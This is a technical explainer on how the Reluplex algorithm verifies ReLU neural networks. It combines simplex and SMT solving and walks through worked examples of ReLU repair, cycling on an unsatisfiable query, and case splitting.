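# How Reluplex repairs violated ReLU constraints inside the simplex method

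## Background: ReLU networks, the simplex method and SMT solvers

Reluplex is an algorithm for proving facts about neural networks. Given a network and a set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, it either finds an input that satisfies all the constraints or proves that none exists. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) combined the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique that combines logical search with arithmetic. The name is short for "ReLU with Simplex". They were interested in safety-critical software such as aircraft controllers. Even if a controller behaves well on a million test inputs, a dangerous input may lie between two of them, because a neural network accepts a continuum of inputs.

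### ReLU networks and queries

A neural network of the kind that Reluplex handles computes its output layer by layer. Each node of a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) forms a weighted sum of the values in the preceding layer, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a very common activation function: it leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into 0. If Vᵢ stands for the column of values in hidden layer i, then

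Vᵢ = max(0, Wᵢ·Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights, the column Bᵢ holds the biases, and the maximum acts on each entry separately. Training settles the weights and biases before verification begins. They enter the problem as constants, so every weighted sum is linear in the unknowns.

The ReLUs are then the only remaining obstacle. For a single neuron, let b be the sum fed into the ReLU and f its output, so that f = max(0, b). Either the neuron is active, with b ≥ 0 and f = b, or it is inactive, with b ≤ 0 and f = 0. These two cases are the neuron's phases, and in each one a linear equation, the phase equation, replaces the maximum.

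A query consists of a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. The solver returns SAT, with an example that meets the constraints, or UNSAT if none exists. To prove that a network has a property, one queries the property's negation. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that should still label a particular photograph of a cat as a cat when the brightness of each pixel changes by at most 0.1. The solver searches for an image within that distance whose "dog" score is at least as high as its "cat" score. UNSAT means that the property holds, and SAT comes with an image that violates it.

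Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and one neuron with b = 2x + 1, and the query is whether f can reach 4. In the active phase, f equals 2x + 1, so x would have to be at least 1.5, which is out of range. In the inactive phase, f is 0. Neither phase has a solution, so the query is UNSAT.

The same procedure works for any ReLU network. Once every neuron has a phase, the query is a system of linear inequalities, which is relatively easy to solve, but n neurons with two phases each give up to 2ⁿ such systems. For 300 neurons, that number has 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete by translating arbitrary instances of the logical problem 3-SAT into networks and queries, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

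Only undecided neurons count towards the exponent, though. If x in the example ranged from 0 to 1, b would never fall below 1, so the neuron would be active for every allowed input and f = b could replace the maximum. Much of the practical work in this field is on finding such neurons with little computation.

### Simplex as a test of feasibility

George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947 to solve optimisation problems, such as choosing the mixture of crops that earns a farmer the most from limited land and fertiliser. Textbook versions have two phases, which are unrelated to the phases of a ReLU. Phase one looks for a feasible point, meaning any point that satisfies all the constraints, and phase two moves from there to the best point. Because a query has nothing to maximise, it needs only phase one, as the blog post *Using the simplex algorithm for SMT solving* explains.

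SMT solvers mostly use a variant of the simplex method that Dutertre and de Moura introduced in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006). It has no objective function, and it first separates each inequality into an equation and a bound. For −2x + y ≥ 2, it creates an auxiliary variable s, adds the equation s = −2x + y, and requires s ≥ 2. Constants also move into the bounds. For example, the neuron equation b = 2x + 1 becomes a = b − 2x, with both bounds of a set to 1. The result is a list of equations without constant terms and, for every variable xᵢ, a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ, either of which may be infinite.

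The equations make up the tableau. Each row expresses one basic variable through the non-basic variables:

xᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ·xⱼ  (xᵢ basic, the sum running over the non-basic xⱼ)

Initially, the auxiliary variables are basic and the original ones are non-basic. The solver also keeps an assignment α, which assigns each variable a current value. All values start at 0. This satisfies the equations, since they have no constant terms, but it may well violate bounds.

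From there the solver works with two operations. An update shifts one non-basic variable xⱼ by some amount δ and recomputes the basic variables that depend on it:

α′(xⱼ) = α(xⱼ) + δ
α′(xᵢ) = α(xᵢ) + δ·Tᵢⱼ  for every basic xᵢ

A pivot changes no values. It exchanges a basic variable xᵢ with a non-basic variable xⱼ whose coefficient Tᵢⱼ is not zero, by solving the row of xᵢ for xⱼ:

xⱼ = (1/Tᵢⱼ)·xᵢ − Σₖ (Tᵢₖ/Tᵢⱼ)·xₖ  (the sum running over the non-basic xₖ other than xⱼ)

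The right-hand side then replaces xⱼ in all the other rows. This only rearranges the equations, so the new tableau has the same solutions as the old one, and the assignment satisfies the tableau before and after every step.

The solver cannot set a basic variable directly, because the variable's row determines its value. To fix a basic variable that is out of bounds, the solver first pivots to make it non-basic and then updates it. The pivot swaps it with a non-basic variable in its row that has slack, meaning room to move in a direction that helps. Suppose xᵢ is below its lower bound. A non-basic variable xⱼ in its row has slack if Tᵢⱼ > 0 and xⱼ is below its upper bound, so that raising xⱼ raises xᵢ, or if Tᵢⱼ < 0 and xⱼ is above its lower bound, so that lowering xⱼ raises xᵢ. If xᵢ is above its upper bound, the sign conditions on Tᵢⱼ are reversed. After the pivot, the update usually moves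 xᵢ exactly to the bound it violated. This may push other variables, including xⱼ, out of bounds, and the solver handles those in later rounds.

Albarghouthi works through an example with two unknowns, which starts from the inequalities x + y ≥ 0, −2x + y ≥ 2 and −10x + y ≥ −5. In simplex form they become

s₁ = x + y, with s₁ ≥ 0
s₂ = −2x + y, with s₂ ≥ 2
s₃ = −10x + y, with s₃ ≥ −5

With everything at 0, only s₂ violates its bound. The variable x has no bounds of its own, so it affords slack, and the solver pivots s₂ with x:

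x = ½y − ½s₂
s₁ = (3/2)y − ½s₂
s₃ = −4y + 5s₂

Now s₂ is non-basic, and an update with δ = 2 raises it to its bound. Given the coefficients of s₂ in the three rows, the update also lowers x and s₁ by 1 each and raises s₃ by 10. This leaves s₁ at −1, which violates its bound. A second round pivots s₁ with y and raises s₁ by 1.

| | x | y | s₁ (at least 0) | s₂ (at least 2) | s₃ (at least −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
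| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first round | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 10 |
| After the second round | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 22/3 |

All variables are within bounds, so the solver stops with SAT, and x = −2/3, y = 2/3 is the solution.

The other possible ending is a row without slack. Take the inequalities x + y ≥ 0, −x − 2y ≥ 2 and −x + y ≥ 1, again with auxiliary variables s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the left-hand sides. If the solver pivots and updates s₂ with y, and then s₁ with x, the row for s₃ reads

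s₃ = −3s₁ − 2s₂

At this point s₁ is 0 and s₂ is 2, so s₃ is −4, but its lower bound is 1. Raising s₃ would require lowering s₁ or s₂, and both are already at their lower bounds, so the solver returns UNSAT. The row proves this result regardless of the steps that produced it. It is equivalent to 3s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ = 0, which holds for all x and y, but the three bounds require the same sum to be at least 5.

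A series of pivots can return the simplex method to the state it started from. Bland's rule prevents this by numbering the variables, always repairing the lowest-numbered basic variable that is out of bounds, and pivoting it with the lowest-numbered non-basic variable that provides slack. *Constructing Cycles in the Simplex Method for DPLL(T)* (Felgenhauer and Middeldorp, 2017) presents a problem with only four variables on which eight pivots that violate the rule restore the initial state exactly, even though the problem has a simple integer solution.

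King (2014), in *Effective Algorithms for the Satisfiability of Quantifier-Free Formulas*, combines the simplex method's pivot and update operations into one step, so non-basic variables always stay within their bounds. Katz and colleagues keep the operations separate and add a rule that moves an out-of-bounds non-basic variable back into range. They need this rule because repairing a ReLU in Reluplex can push a non-basic variable past a bound.

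### Satisfiability modulo theories

Simplex can handle a conjunction of linear inequalities, but it cannot handle "or". SMT solvers add this ability by combining a SAT engine with a theory solver, in an architecture called DPLL(T). The SAT engine, a search procedure for purely logical formulas, chooses among the alternatives, treating each inequality as a true-or-false statement and ignoring its arithmetic. The theory solver then checks whether any numbers satisfy all the chosen statements. For linear arithmetic, the theory solver is usually simplex.

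In a small example from Albarghouthi, the formula requires x ≥ 10 and also either x < 0 or y ≥ 0. The SAT engine might first set both x ≥ 10 and x < 0 to true, which is consistent when the inequalities are treated as Boolean variables, but the theory solver rejects the pair because no number satisfies both. The SAT engine then adds a clause that forbids this pair and searches again, finding an assignment where x ≥ 10 and y ≥ 0 are true and x < 0 is false. The theory solver accepts this assignment and returns values such as x = 10, y = 0.

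When simplex rejects a choice, the reason can be read from the row without slack. The bounds that block this row cannot all hold at once, so the SAT engine can rule out every future choice that contains all of them. In the infeasible example above, the contradictory set is s₁ ≥ 0, s₂ ≥ 2 and s₃ ≥ 1, and any other inequalities in the problem would not belong to it. Simplex also handles the SAT engine's frequent backtracking well. Withdrawing a choice only loosens bounds, so, as King shows, the solver can keep its tableau and assignment and continue from there.

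### How solvers handled a ReLU before 2017

A ReLU fits into this scheme without any new theory. In the input language of SMT solvers one can write it as an if-then-else term: f equals b if b ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise. The solver rewrites the term into plain logic, along these lines:

(b < 0 or f = b) and (b ≥ 0 or f = 0)

The encoding is exact, but simplex cannot use the connection between b and f until the SAT engine has chosen a phase for the neuron. The theory solver then receives f = b for the active phase or f = 0 for the inactive one. Before that, simplex treats b and f as unrelated variables, so the SAT engine has to choose phases for one neuron after another before simplex can detect a contradiction.

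Learning from a contradiction may rule out only a few combinations of phases. If the contradiction involves the phases of k of the n neurons, the resulting clause removes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ combinations, which is half of them when k is 1 but only one when k is n. In a fully connected network, each output depends on every neuron in the layers before it, so a conflict between an input constraint and an output constraint can easily involve a large share of the phase equations. Katz and colleagues report that they and others also saw the exponential worst case in practice, and they judged the approach usable only for very small networks.

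Mixed-integer programming offered another route. Solvers of this type accept linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. One introduces a binary variable z for each neuron, 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and a very large constant M:

f ≥ 0
b − M·(1 − z) ≤ f ≤ b + M·(1 − z)
f ≤ M·z
b ≤ M·z

With z = 1 the second line forces f = b, and the last two lines demand only that f and b stay below M, which is no restriction if M is large enough. With z = 0 the last two lines force f = 0 and b ≤ 0, and the second line goes slack. (The version in the 2017 paper has a pair of binary variables that add up to 1, which comes to the same thing.)

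A mixed-integer solver typically begins by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear, and then branches on z = 0 and z = 1 where the answer comes out fractional. With a large M, the relaxed problem barely constrains the ReLUs, so the solver has to branch to enforce them. For example, M = 1000 and z = ½ allow b = −3 and f = 5, although a ReLU should output 0 for a negative input. A smaller M would tie f more closely to b, but an M below the largest magnitude that b can reach would exclude valid solutions. Katz and colleagues observed much the same enumeration with this encoding as with the if-then-else encoding.

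Albarghouthi traces the first encoding of a neural network as constraints for verification to Pulina and Tacchella in 2010. They replaced smooth sigmoid activations with piecewise linear approximations, passed the problem to an SMT solver, and handled networks of at most 20 hidden nodes. In 2016, Bastani and colleagues avoided choosing phases by restricting the search to a neighbourhood of one input so small that no ReLU changes phase inside it. This leaves a single linear problem, but the result doesn't cover inputs further away. In 2017, Katz and colleagues reported that dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer with 10 to 20 nodes, while the networks in their own experiments had 300 ReLUs each. They reached this size by having the theory solver handle the constraint f = max(0, b) directly, alongside the bounds, so that simplex could continue while a ReLU's phase was still undecided.

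## A satisfiable query solved by repair alone

Katz and colleagues write the ReLU constraint as a relation, ReLU(b, f), which the theory solver accepts alongside linear inequalities. A network and its query can then be written as a list of constraints with no "or" in it, so the SAT engine has nothing to decide at the outset. Simplex starts on the equations and bounds, and the solver repairs any violated ReLU constraints along the way. The running example of the 2017 paper is a network with two hidden neurons, small enough to follow every value through this process.

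### ReLU pairs and configurations

Each hidden neuron is represented by two separate variables, b and f, which form a ReLU pair. The backward variable b appears in the equation that connects the neuron to the preceding layer, and the forward variable f appears in the equations of the following layer. The pair is broken if the current values do not satisfy f = max(0, b).

For simplex, this splits the network at every ReLU. The first hidden layer's equations contain the inputs and that layer's b variables. The second hidden layer's equations contain the first layer's f variables and the second layer's b variables, and so on up to the output. No variable occurs in two of these groups, and pivoting never mixes them. As long as the query only bounds individual inputs and outputs, simplex solves each group separately, and a value can pass from one group to the next only when the solver corrects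 a ReLU pair.

Katz and colleagues call the solver's state a configuration and write it as

⟨B, T, l, u, α, R⟩

The first five parts of a configuration come from simplex: the set B of basic variables, the tableau T, the lower bounds l, the upper bounds u and the assignment α. The sixth, R, is the list of ReLU pairs. Two further configurations, SAT and UNSAT, end the search. All values start at 0 and max(0, 0) = 0, so no pair is broken initially. Pairs break later, when simplex changes b or f to satisfy a bound.

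### The added rules

Most of simplex carries over unchanged. The solver still pivots and updates to bring variables back within their bounds, and it still returns UNSAT when a row has no slack. That answer remains correct, because adding ReLU constraints to a contradictory list cannot make it satisfiable. The rule for success does change, because values within bounds are no longer enough. Four rules do the work in the absence of splitting:

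| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | The pair is broken, b is non-basic and f ≥ 0 | Sets b to the value of f |
| Update_f | The pair is broken and f is non-basic | Sets f to max(0, b) |
| PivotForRelu | b or f is basic, and its row contains a non-basic variable with a non-zero coefficient | Exchanges the two variables |
| ReluSuccess | All variables are within bounds and no pair is broken | Returns SAT |

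A fifth, ReluSplit, replaces the problem by two, one for each phase of a chosen ReLU. The example never needs it.

If a pair has b = −2 and f = 3, Update_b can repair it by raising b to 3, or Update_f can repair it by lowering f to 0. If b = 2 and f = 0, Update_b can lower b to 0, or Update_f can raise f to 2. Update_b requires f ≥ 0 because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, while Update_f works for any values of b and f.

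Both rules are ordinary simplex updates, with δ = α(f) − α(b) for Update_b and δ = max(0, α(b)) − α(f) for Update_f. Neither rule checks bounds, so a repair can push the changed variable, or any basic variable that changes with it, out of bounds.

PivotForRelu covers the case in which both variables of a broken pair are basic. The solver cannot set either one directly, and the simplex rules may not help, since every variable may be within its bounds. PivotForRelu makes b or f non-basic so that Update_b or Update_f can change it. The pivot requires only a non-zero coefficient, not slack, because it is meant to free a variable of the pair rather than correct a bound.

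This case is common once a search is under way. Each auxiliary variable represents a network equation and has equal lower and upper bounds. Once it is non-basic and sits at that value, it cannot move, so it is never selected for a pivot again under the simplex rules. Network variables replace the auxiliary variables in the basis. There is one equation for each hidden neuron and each output, so about half of the network's variables are basic by the time all the auxiliary variables have left, and both members of many pairs are likely to be basic.

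Mitra's lecture slides, *Verifying Neural Networks*, give pseudocode for Reluplex with a stricter rule. It makes both variables of the pair non-basic before changing one of them, and it forbids a pivot that merely exchanges the two. The 2017 rules require only the variable about to change to be non-basic. The difference matters when a query links inputs and outputs in a single inequality, which can join separate groups of equations so that the row of f contains b. Updating b then changes f as well, and the pair may still violate the ReLU constraint. When both variables are non-basic, changing one does not affect the other.

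### Bounds first, ReLUs second

The rules specify which steps are allowed, but not which to take first. The implementation by Katz and colleagues corrects every out-of-bounds variable before it repairs a broken pair. If the repair pushes a variable out of bounds, the solver returns to simplex before repairing another pair.

At each repair, the solver therefore has a solution to the linear relaxation, which is the query with its equations and bounds kept and its unsplit ReLU constraints dropped. If the relaxation has no solution, simplex detects this and the solver returns UNSAT without any repair. This order also ensures that the condition f ≥ 0 in Update_b holds for every pair, because every f has a lower bound of 0 and all variables are within bounds before a repair starts.

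### The run

The example network has an input x, two hidden neurons with pairs (b₁, f₁) and (b₂, f₂), and an output y. All biases are 0. The weight from x to the second neuron is −1, and the other three weights are 1:

b₁ = x
b₂ = −x
y = f₁ + f₂

The query asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Three auxiliary variables turn the equations into a tableau:

a₁ = −x + b₁
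a₂ = x + b₂
a₃ = −f₁ − f₂ + y

Each auxiliary variable has lower and upper bounds of 0, and its current value is the error in the corresponding network equation. The other bounds are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1, f₁ ≥ 0 and f₂ ≥ 0. The backward variables b₁ and b₂ have no bounds.

With everything at 0, only y is out of bounds. It is non-basic, so the solver updates it to 0.5 directly. This also raises a₃ to 0.5, above its upper bound. To lower a₃, the solver could raise f₁ or f₂. Lowering y would help too, but y is already at its lower bound. The solver pivots a₃ with f₁ and updates a₃ back to 0, which raises f₁ to 0.5. The tableau is now

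a₁ = −x + b₁
a₂ = x + b₂
f₁ = −f₂ + y − a₃

All variables are within their bounds, so plain simplex would stop here and return SAT. But the network could not produce these values, because the input and both weighted sums are 0 while the first neuron outputs 0.5 instead of 0. Reluplex cannot apply ReluSuccess because the first pair violates its ReLU constraint.

The solver repairs it with Update_b, which raises b₁ from 0 to 0.5. No pivot is necessary because b₁ is non-basic. Both pairs now hold, but b₁ also occurs in the row of a₁, so a₁ rises to 0.5 and leaves its bounds. In the network, the first neuron now has a weighted sum of 0.5 although the input is still 0.

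From here on, ordinary simplex steps suffice. The solver pivots a₁ with x and updates a₁ back to 0, which raises x to 0.5:

x = b₁ − a₁
a₂ = b₁ + b₂ − a₁
f₁ = −f₂ + y − a₃

The new value of x disturbs the equation of the second neuron, and a₂ rises to 0.5. A last round pivots a₂ with b₂ and updates a₂ to 0, which lowers b₂ to −0.5:

x = b₁ − a₁
b₂ = −b₁ + a₁ + a₂
f₁ = −f₂ + y − a₃

| | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
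|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pivot a₃ with f₁, update a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair: set b₁ to f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, update a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂, update a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

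The second pair still satisfies its ReLU constraint after the last step, since max(0, −0.5) is 0 and f₂ is 0. Every variable is also within its bounds, so ReluSuccess applies and the solver returns SAT with the input 0.5. Anyone can check the answer without trusting the solver by evaluating the network at 0.5, which gives the hidden outputs 0.5 and 0, which add up to 0.5.

The run took three pivots and one repair, with no split. A solver that enumerates phases would check up to four combinations for the two neurons. Only the combination with the first neuron active and the second inactive has a solution. In the other three, the phases force x, and therefore y, to be 0. Reluplex reached the satisfiable combination without choosing a phase. The second neuron became inactive because a simplex step happened to lower b₂.

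The single repair was also the only step that passed a value across a ReLU. The first pivot satisfied the equation between the hidden layer and the output. Update_b then copied the resulting 0.5 from f₁ to b₁, and the last two pivots adjusted the input and the second neuron to match.

Simplex alone can settle a different query on the same network, one that requires the output to lie between −1 and −0.1. The solver lowers y to −0.1, which takes a₃ to −0.1, below its bound of 0. Raising a₃ requires a smaller f₁, a smaller f₂ or a larger y, but all three are already at the bounds that prevent these changes. The solver therefore returns UNSAT before any ReLU pair is violated.

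### What the example network computes

The 2017 paper describes the network inaccurately. Katz and colleagues state that its output always equals its input. The printed equations add the two hidden outputs, which gives

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

For an input of −1, the output is therefore 1. The error is in the sentence, not in the third equation, although changing a sign there to give y = f₁ − f₂ would indeed return x. Katz and colleagues draw the network with the same weights as the equations, and of the four, only the weight from the input to the second neuron is negative. The error doesn't affect the example, because |x| and x are equal on the interval from 0 to 1.

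Because x lies between 0 and 1, b₁ = x is never negative and b₂ = −x is never positive, so each neuron has only one possible phase. A solver that derived these bounds first could replace both ReLUs with their phase equations, leaving a purely linear problem.

Repair also works when the bounds leave both neurons undecided, as they do if x may range from −1 to 1. The same sequence of steps still leads to x = 0.5. There is now a second region of solutions, with x between −1 and −0.5. The solver reaches it if it starts by pivoting a₃ with f₂. It then repairs the second pair by raising b₂ to 0.5, and two more pivots produce x = −0.5. Which solution the solver finds depends on its choice between two variables that were equally good candidates for the simplex pivot.

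### Changing b or changing f

When both variables of a broken pair are non-basic, the solver may use either Update_b or Update_f. The 2017 rules give neither priority, and Mitra writes the two assignments with an "or" between them. They pass values through the network in opposite directions. Update_b keeps the neuron's current output, so the solver must adjust values in the earlier layers to produce a matching sum. Update_f keeps the sum, so the solver must adjust values in the later layers to fit the resulting output.

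If only one of the two variables is non-basic, changing that one avoids a pivot, though the repair may be useless. Avoiding a pivot matters in a large tableau because a pivot substitutes an expression into every row that contains the entering variable. Update_b was therefore the natural choice in the run above, where b₁ was non-basic and f₁ was basic.

In the original query, with x between 0 and 1, the solver could instead pivot a₃ with f₂ in the first round, since f₁ and f₂ both have slack. Then f₂ is 0.5 and b₂ is 0, so the second pair is broken. Again b is non-basic, so the solver can apply Update_b without a pivot. It raises b₂ to 0.5, which raises a₂ = x + b₂ to 0.5. To bring a₂ back down, the solver must lower x or b₂. Since x is already at its lower bound of 0, the solver returns b₂ to 0. The variables now have the same values as before the repair, but b₂ is basic.

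No other outcome was possible, because the second neuron's weighted sum is −x, which cannot be positive for an allowed input. Setting b₂ to 0.5 therefore contradicts the query. Update_b cannot detect this conflict because it uses only the two values of the pair, and the conflict comes from the preceding layer's equation and the bound on the input.

Changing f₂ does lead out of the dead end. Both b₂ and f₂ are now basic, so the solver needs PivotForRelu first. It exchanges f₂ with f₁, and Update_f then sets f₂ to max(0, 0) = 0. In response, f₁ rises to 0.5 to keep the output where it is. All values are now the same as after the first pivot of the original run, and one more repair and one more pivot complete the search:

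| | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot a₃ with f₂, update a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair: set b₂ to f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂, update a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pivot f₂ with f₁, repair: set f₂ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair: set b₁ to f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
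| Pivot a₁ with x, update a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This run reaches the same solution with four pivots and three repairs. Repairing f₂ fixes the second pair but breaks the first, so the number of broken pairs does not fall. The repair helps only because the input can satisfy the first pair.

The choice of pivot matters as much as the choice between b and f. If PivotForRelu had exchanged f₂ with y, the same repair would have lowered y to 0, below its bound of 0.5. Simplex would then have had to raise f₁ or f₂ to bring y back within its bounds, and raising f₂ would have broken the second pair again. In the original run, after the repair of b₁, simplex could also have lowered a₁ by pivoting it with b₁ instead of x, since b₁ had slack too. That would have returned b₁ to 0 and undone the repair.

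These detours all occur because simplex corrects bounds without regard to ReLU pairs, while Update_b and Update_f correct pairs without regard to bounds. A rule such as Bland's guarantees that each round of simplex ends, but it does not limit the number of rounds, because every repair can start a new one. In a fully connected network, a changed f also enters the equation of every neuron in the next layer, so one repair can violate many network equations or break many other pairs, depending on which variables are basic.

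The solver could get stuck in a loop even on the small query above. After the failed repair of b₂, it could exchange b₂ with a₂, raise b₂ to 0.5 again, and let simplex lower it again. Mitra warns that without case splitting, the solver could alternate forever between simplex and ReLU repairs. Reluplex therefore limits how often it works on the same pair before it splits. Here a different repair would also have ended the loop, since the query has a solution that repair can find.

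## An unsatisfiable query on which repair cycles until the solver splits

Repairs cannot reach a solution when the query is unsatisfiable, so if simplex cannot refute the query either, the solver needs another way to stop. The same two-neuron network can produce this situation.

The query is whether the output y can lie between 1.5 and 2 when the input x is between −1 and 1. It cannot, because y = |x|. The weighted sums b₁ = x and b₂ = −x stay between −1 and 1, so f₁ and f₂ stay between 0 and 1. The solver starts with these bounds and, for now, derives no others during the run.

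### The cycle

The tableau is the same as before:

a₁ = −x + b₁
a₂ = x + b₂
a₃ = −f₁ − f₂ + y

With everything at 0, only y is out of bounds. The solver raises it to 1.5, which takes a₃ to 1.5. It pivots a₃ with f₁ and returns a₃ to 0, so f₁ rises to 1.5:

f₁ = −f₂ + y − a₃

This is above the upper bound of f₁. In this row, y is at its lower bound and a₃ is at its upper bound, so only f₂ has slack. The solver pivots f₁ with f₂ and lowers f₁ to 1, which raises f₂ to 0.5:

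f₂ = −f₁ + y − a₃

Every variable is now within its bounds. Simplex has found a solution to the linear relaxation by treating f₁ and f₂ as independent, although in the network at least one of them is always 0. Both pairs violate their ReLU constraints, because b₁ and b₂ are still 0 while f₁ and f₂ are not.

Suppose the solver repairs the first pair with Update_f, which sets f₁ to max(0, 0) = 0 and raises f₂ to 1.5, above its bound. Simplex can lower f₂ only by raising f₁, so it pivots f₂ with f₁ and sets f₂ to 1, which brings f₁ back to 0.5. The solver then repairs the second pair in the same way. It sets f₂ to 0, which raises f₁ to 1.5, so simplex pivots f₁ with f₂ and sets f₁ to 1.

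| | f₁ | f₂ | y | a₃ | Basic variable in the third row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a₃ |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | a₃ |
| Pivot a₃ with f₁, update a₃ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | f₁ |
| Pivot f₁ with f₂, update f₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | f₂ |
| Repair: set f₁ to 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | f₂ |
| Pivot f₂ with f₁, update f₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | f₁ |
| Repair: set f₂ to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | f₁ |
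| Pivot f₁ with f₂, update f₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | f₂ |

The variables x, b₁, b₂, a₁ and a₂ stay at 0 throughout. After the last step, the values and the tableau are the same as before the first repair, so a solver that keeps making the same choices will repeat these steps forever.

Changing b instead of f leads to a different loop. If the solver starts by raising b₁ to 1 to repair the first pair, simplex raises x to 1 and lowers b₂ to −1. The first pair now holds, but the second is violated because f₂ is 0.5 when it should be 0. Setting f₂ to 0 requires a pivot with f₁ and pushes f₁ to 1.5. Simplex then lowers f₁ to 1, which returns f₂ to 0.5, and the solver keeps repairing the second pair in the same way.

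### Why the order of repairs cannot help

Repairs never change a bound, and pivots preserve the solutions of the equations, so the linear relaxation stays the same. If the relaxation has a solution, simplex can never find a row without slack that proves it infeasible, so the solver cannot return UNSAT. If the query has no solution, no assignment can satisfy all the bounds and all the ReLU pairs, so the solver cannot return SAT either. If a query is unsatisfiable but its relaxation is satisfiable, the solver therefore keeps repairing forever unless it splits, whichever pairs and variables it chooses.

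Bland's rule can prevent cycles in the simplex method because every simplex problem has a final state to reach. This query has no final state that the solver can reach by repairs alone, so no ordering of the repairs could prevent the cycle. The solver also cannot treat a repeated state as evidence that the query is unsatisfiable, since the earlier query had a loop too and was satisfiable.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) also notes that repair need not converge, and classifies Reluplex as a form of branch and bound. Such methods divide a problem into smaller ones and discard those whose relaxations have no solution. In this view, repair searches for a solution within one branch. To refute a branch whose relaxation is satisfiable, the solver must change the relaxation by splitting or tightening bounds.

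### Splitting on the first pair

The implementation by Katz and colleagues keeps a count for each ReLU pair. It adds 1 whenever it changes b or f to repair the pair, and whenever PivotForRelu pivots one of the pair's variables. When the count reaches the splitting threshold, which they set to 5, the solver splits on that pair.

In the cycle above, the variable to be changed is always non-basic, so PivotForRelu never comes into play. The repairs alternate between the two pairs, and the ninth is the fifth for the first pair. (In Albarghouthi's version, the solver splits only when it has considered a pair more than the threshold number of times, which would delay the split to the eleventh repair.)

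The split creates one branch with b₁ ≥ 0 and f₁ = b₁ and another with b₁ ≤ 0 and f₁ = 0. Each branch needs both the bound on b₁ and the equation for f₁. The rule printed in 2017 does not impose both, which matters for the correctness proof.

The ninth repair has just set f₁ to 0, which leaves f₂ at 1.5. The third row is

f₂ = −f₁ + y − a₃

In the inactive branch, f₁ can no longer rise above 0. Since y cannot decrease and a₃ cannot increase, f₂ cannot decrease to 1, so simplex returns UNSAT immediately.

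The active branch takes longer. The phase equation becomes a new row, a₄ = f₁ − b₁, with both bounds of a₄ set to 0. Simplex then needs four pivots, each of which is the only one possible:

1. It pivots f₂ with f₁ and sets f₂ to 1. This raises f₁ to 0.5, and a₄ rises to 0.5.
2. It pivots a₄ with b₁ and returns a₄ to 0, which raises b₁ and a₁ to 0.5.
3. It pivots a₁ with x and returns a₁ to 0, which raises x and a₂ to 0.5.
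4. It pivots a₂ with b₂ and returns a₂ to 0, which lowers b₂ to −0.5.

The tableau is now

f₁ = −f₂ + y − a₃
b₁ = −f₂ + y − a₃ − a₄
x = −f₂ + y − a₁ − a₃ − a₄
b₂ = f₂ − y + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄

All variables are within their bounds and the first pair holds, with b₁ = f₁ = 0.5, but the second pair is violated, with b₂ = −0.5 and f₂ = 1. Simplex cannot refute this branch because nothing yet connects f₂ to b₂. One neuron's phase equation was therefore enough to close the inactive branch but not the active one.

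The solver therefore goes back to repairing and sets f₂ to 0. This is the tenth repair overall and the fifth for the second pair, so if the counts carry over from before the first split, the solver now splits on the second pair. The values at this point are f₁ = b₁ = x = 1.5 and b₂ = −1.5. In the inactive branch, f₂ has to stay at 0, and the row for f₁ has no slack to bring f₁ down to 1. In the active branch, the new row a₅ = f₂ − b₂ becomes

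a₅ = y − a₁ − a₂ − a₃ − a₄

Its value is 1.5, but it has to be 0. Lowering it would require decreasing y or increasing an auxiliary variable, but y is already at its lower bound and the auxiliary variables are at their upper bounds. If both neurons were active, the two hidden outputs would be x and −x, so y would be 0. The row encodes this relationship.

After ten repairs and two splits, all three branches have failed, so the query is UNSAT. Enumerating the phases would have produced four linear problems. Reluplex avoided one because the second neuron's phase made no difference when the first was inactive.

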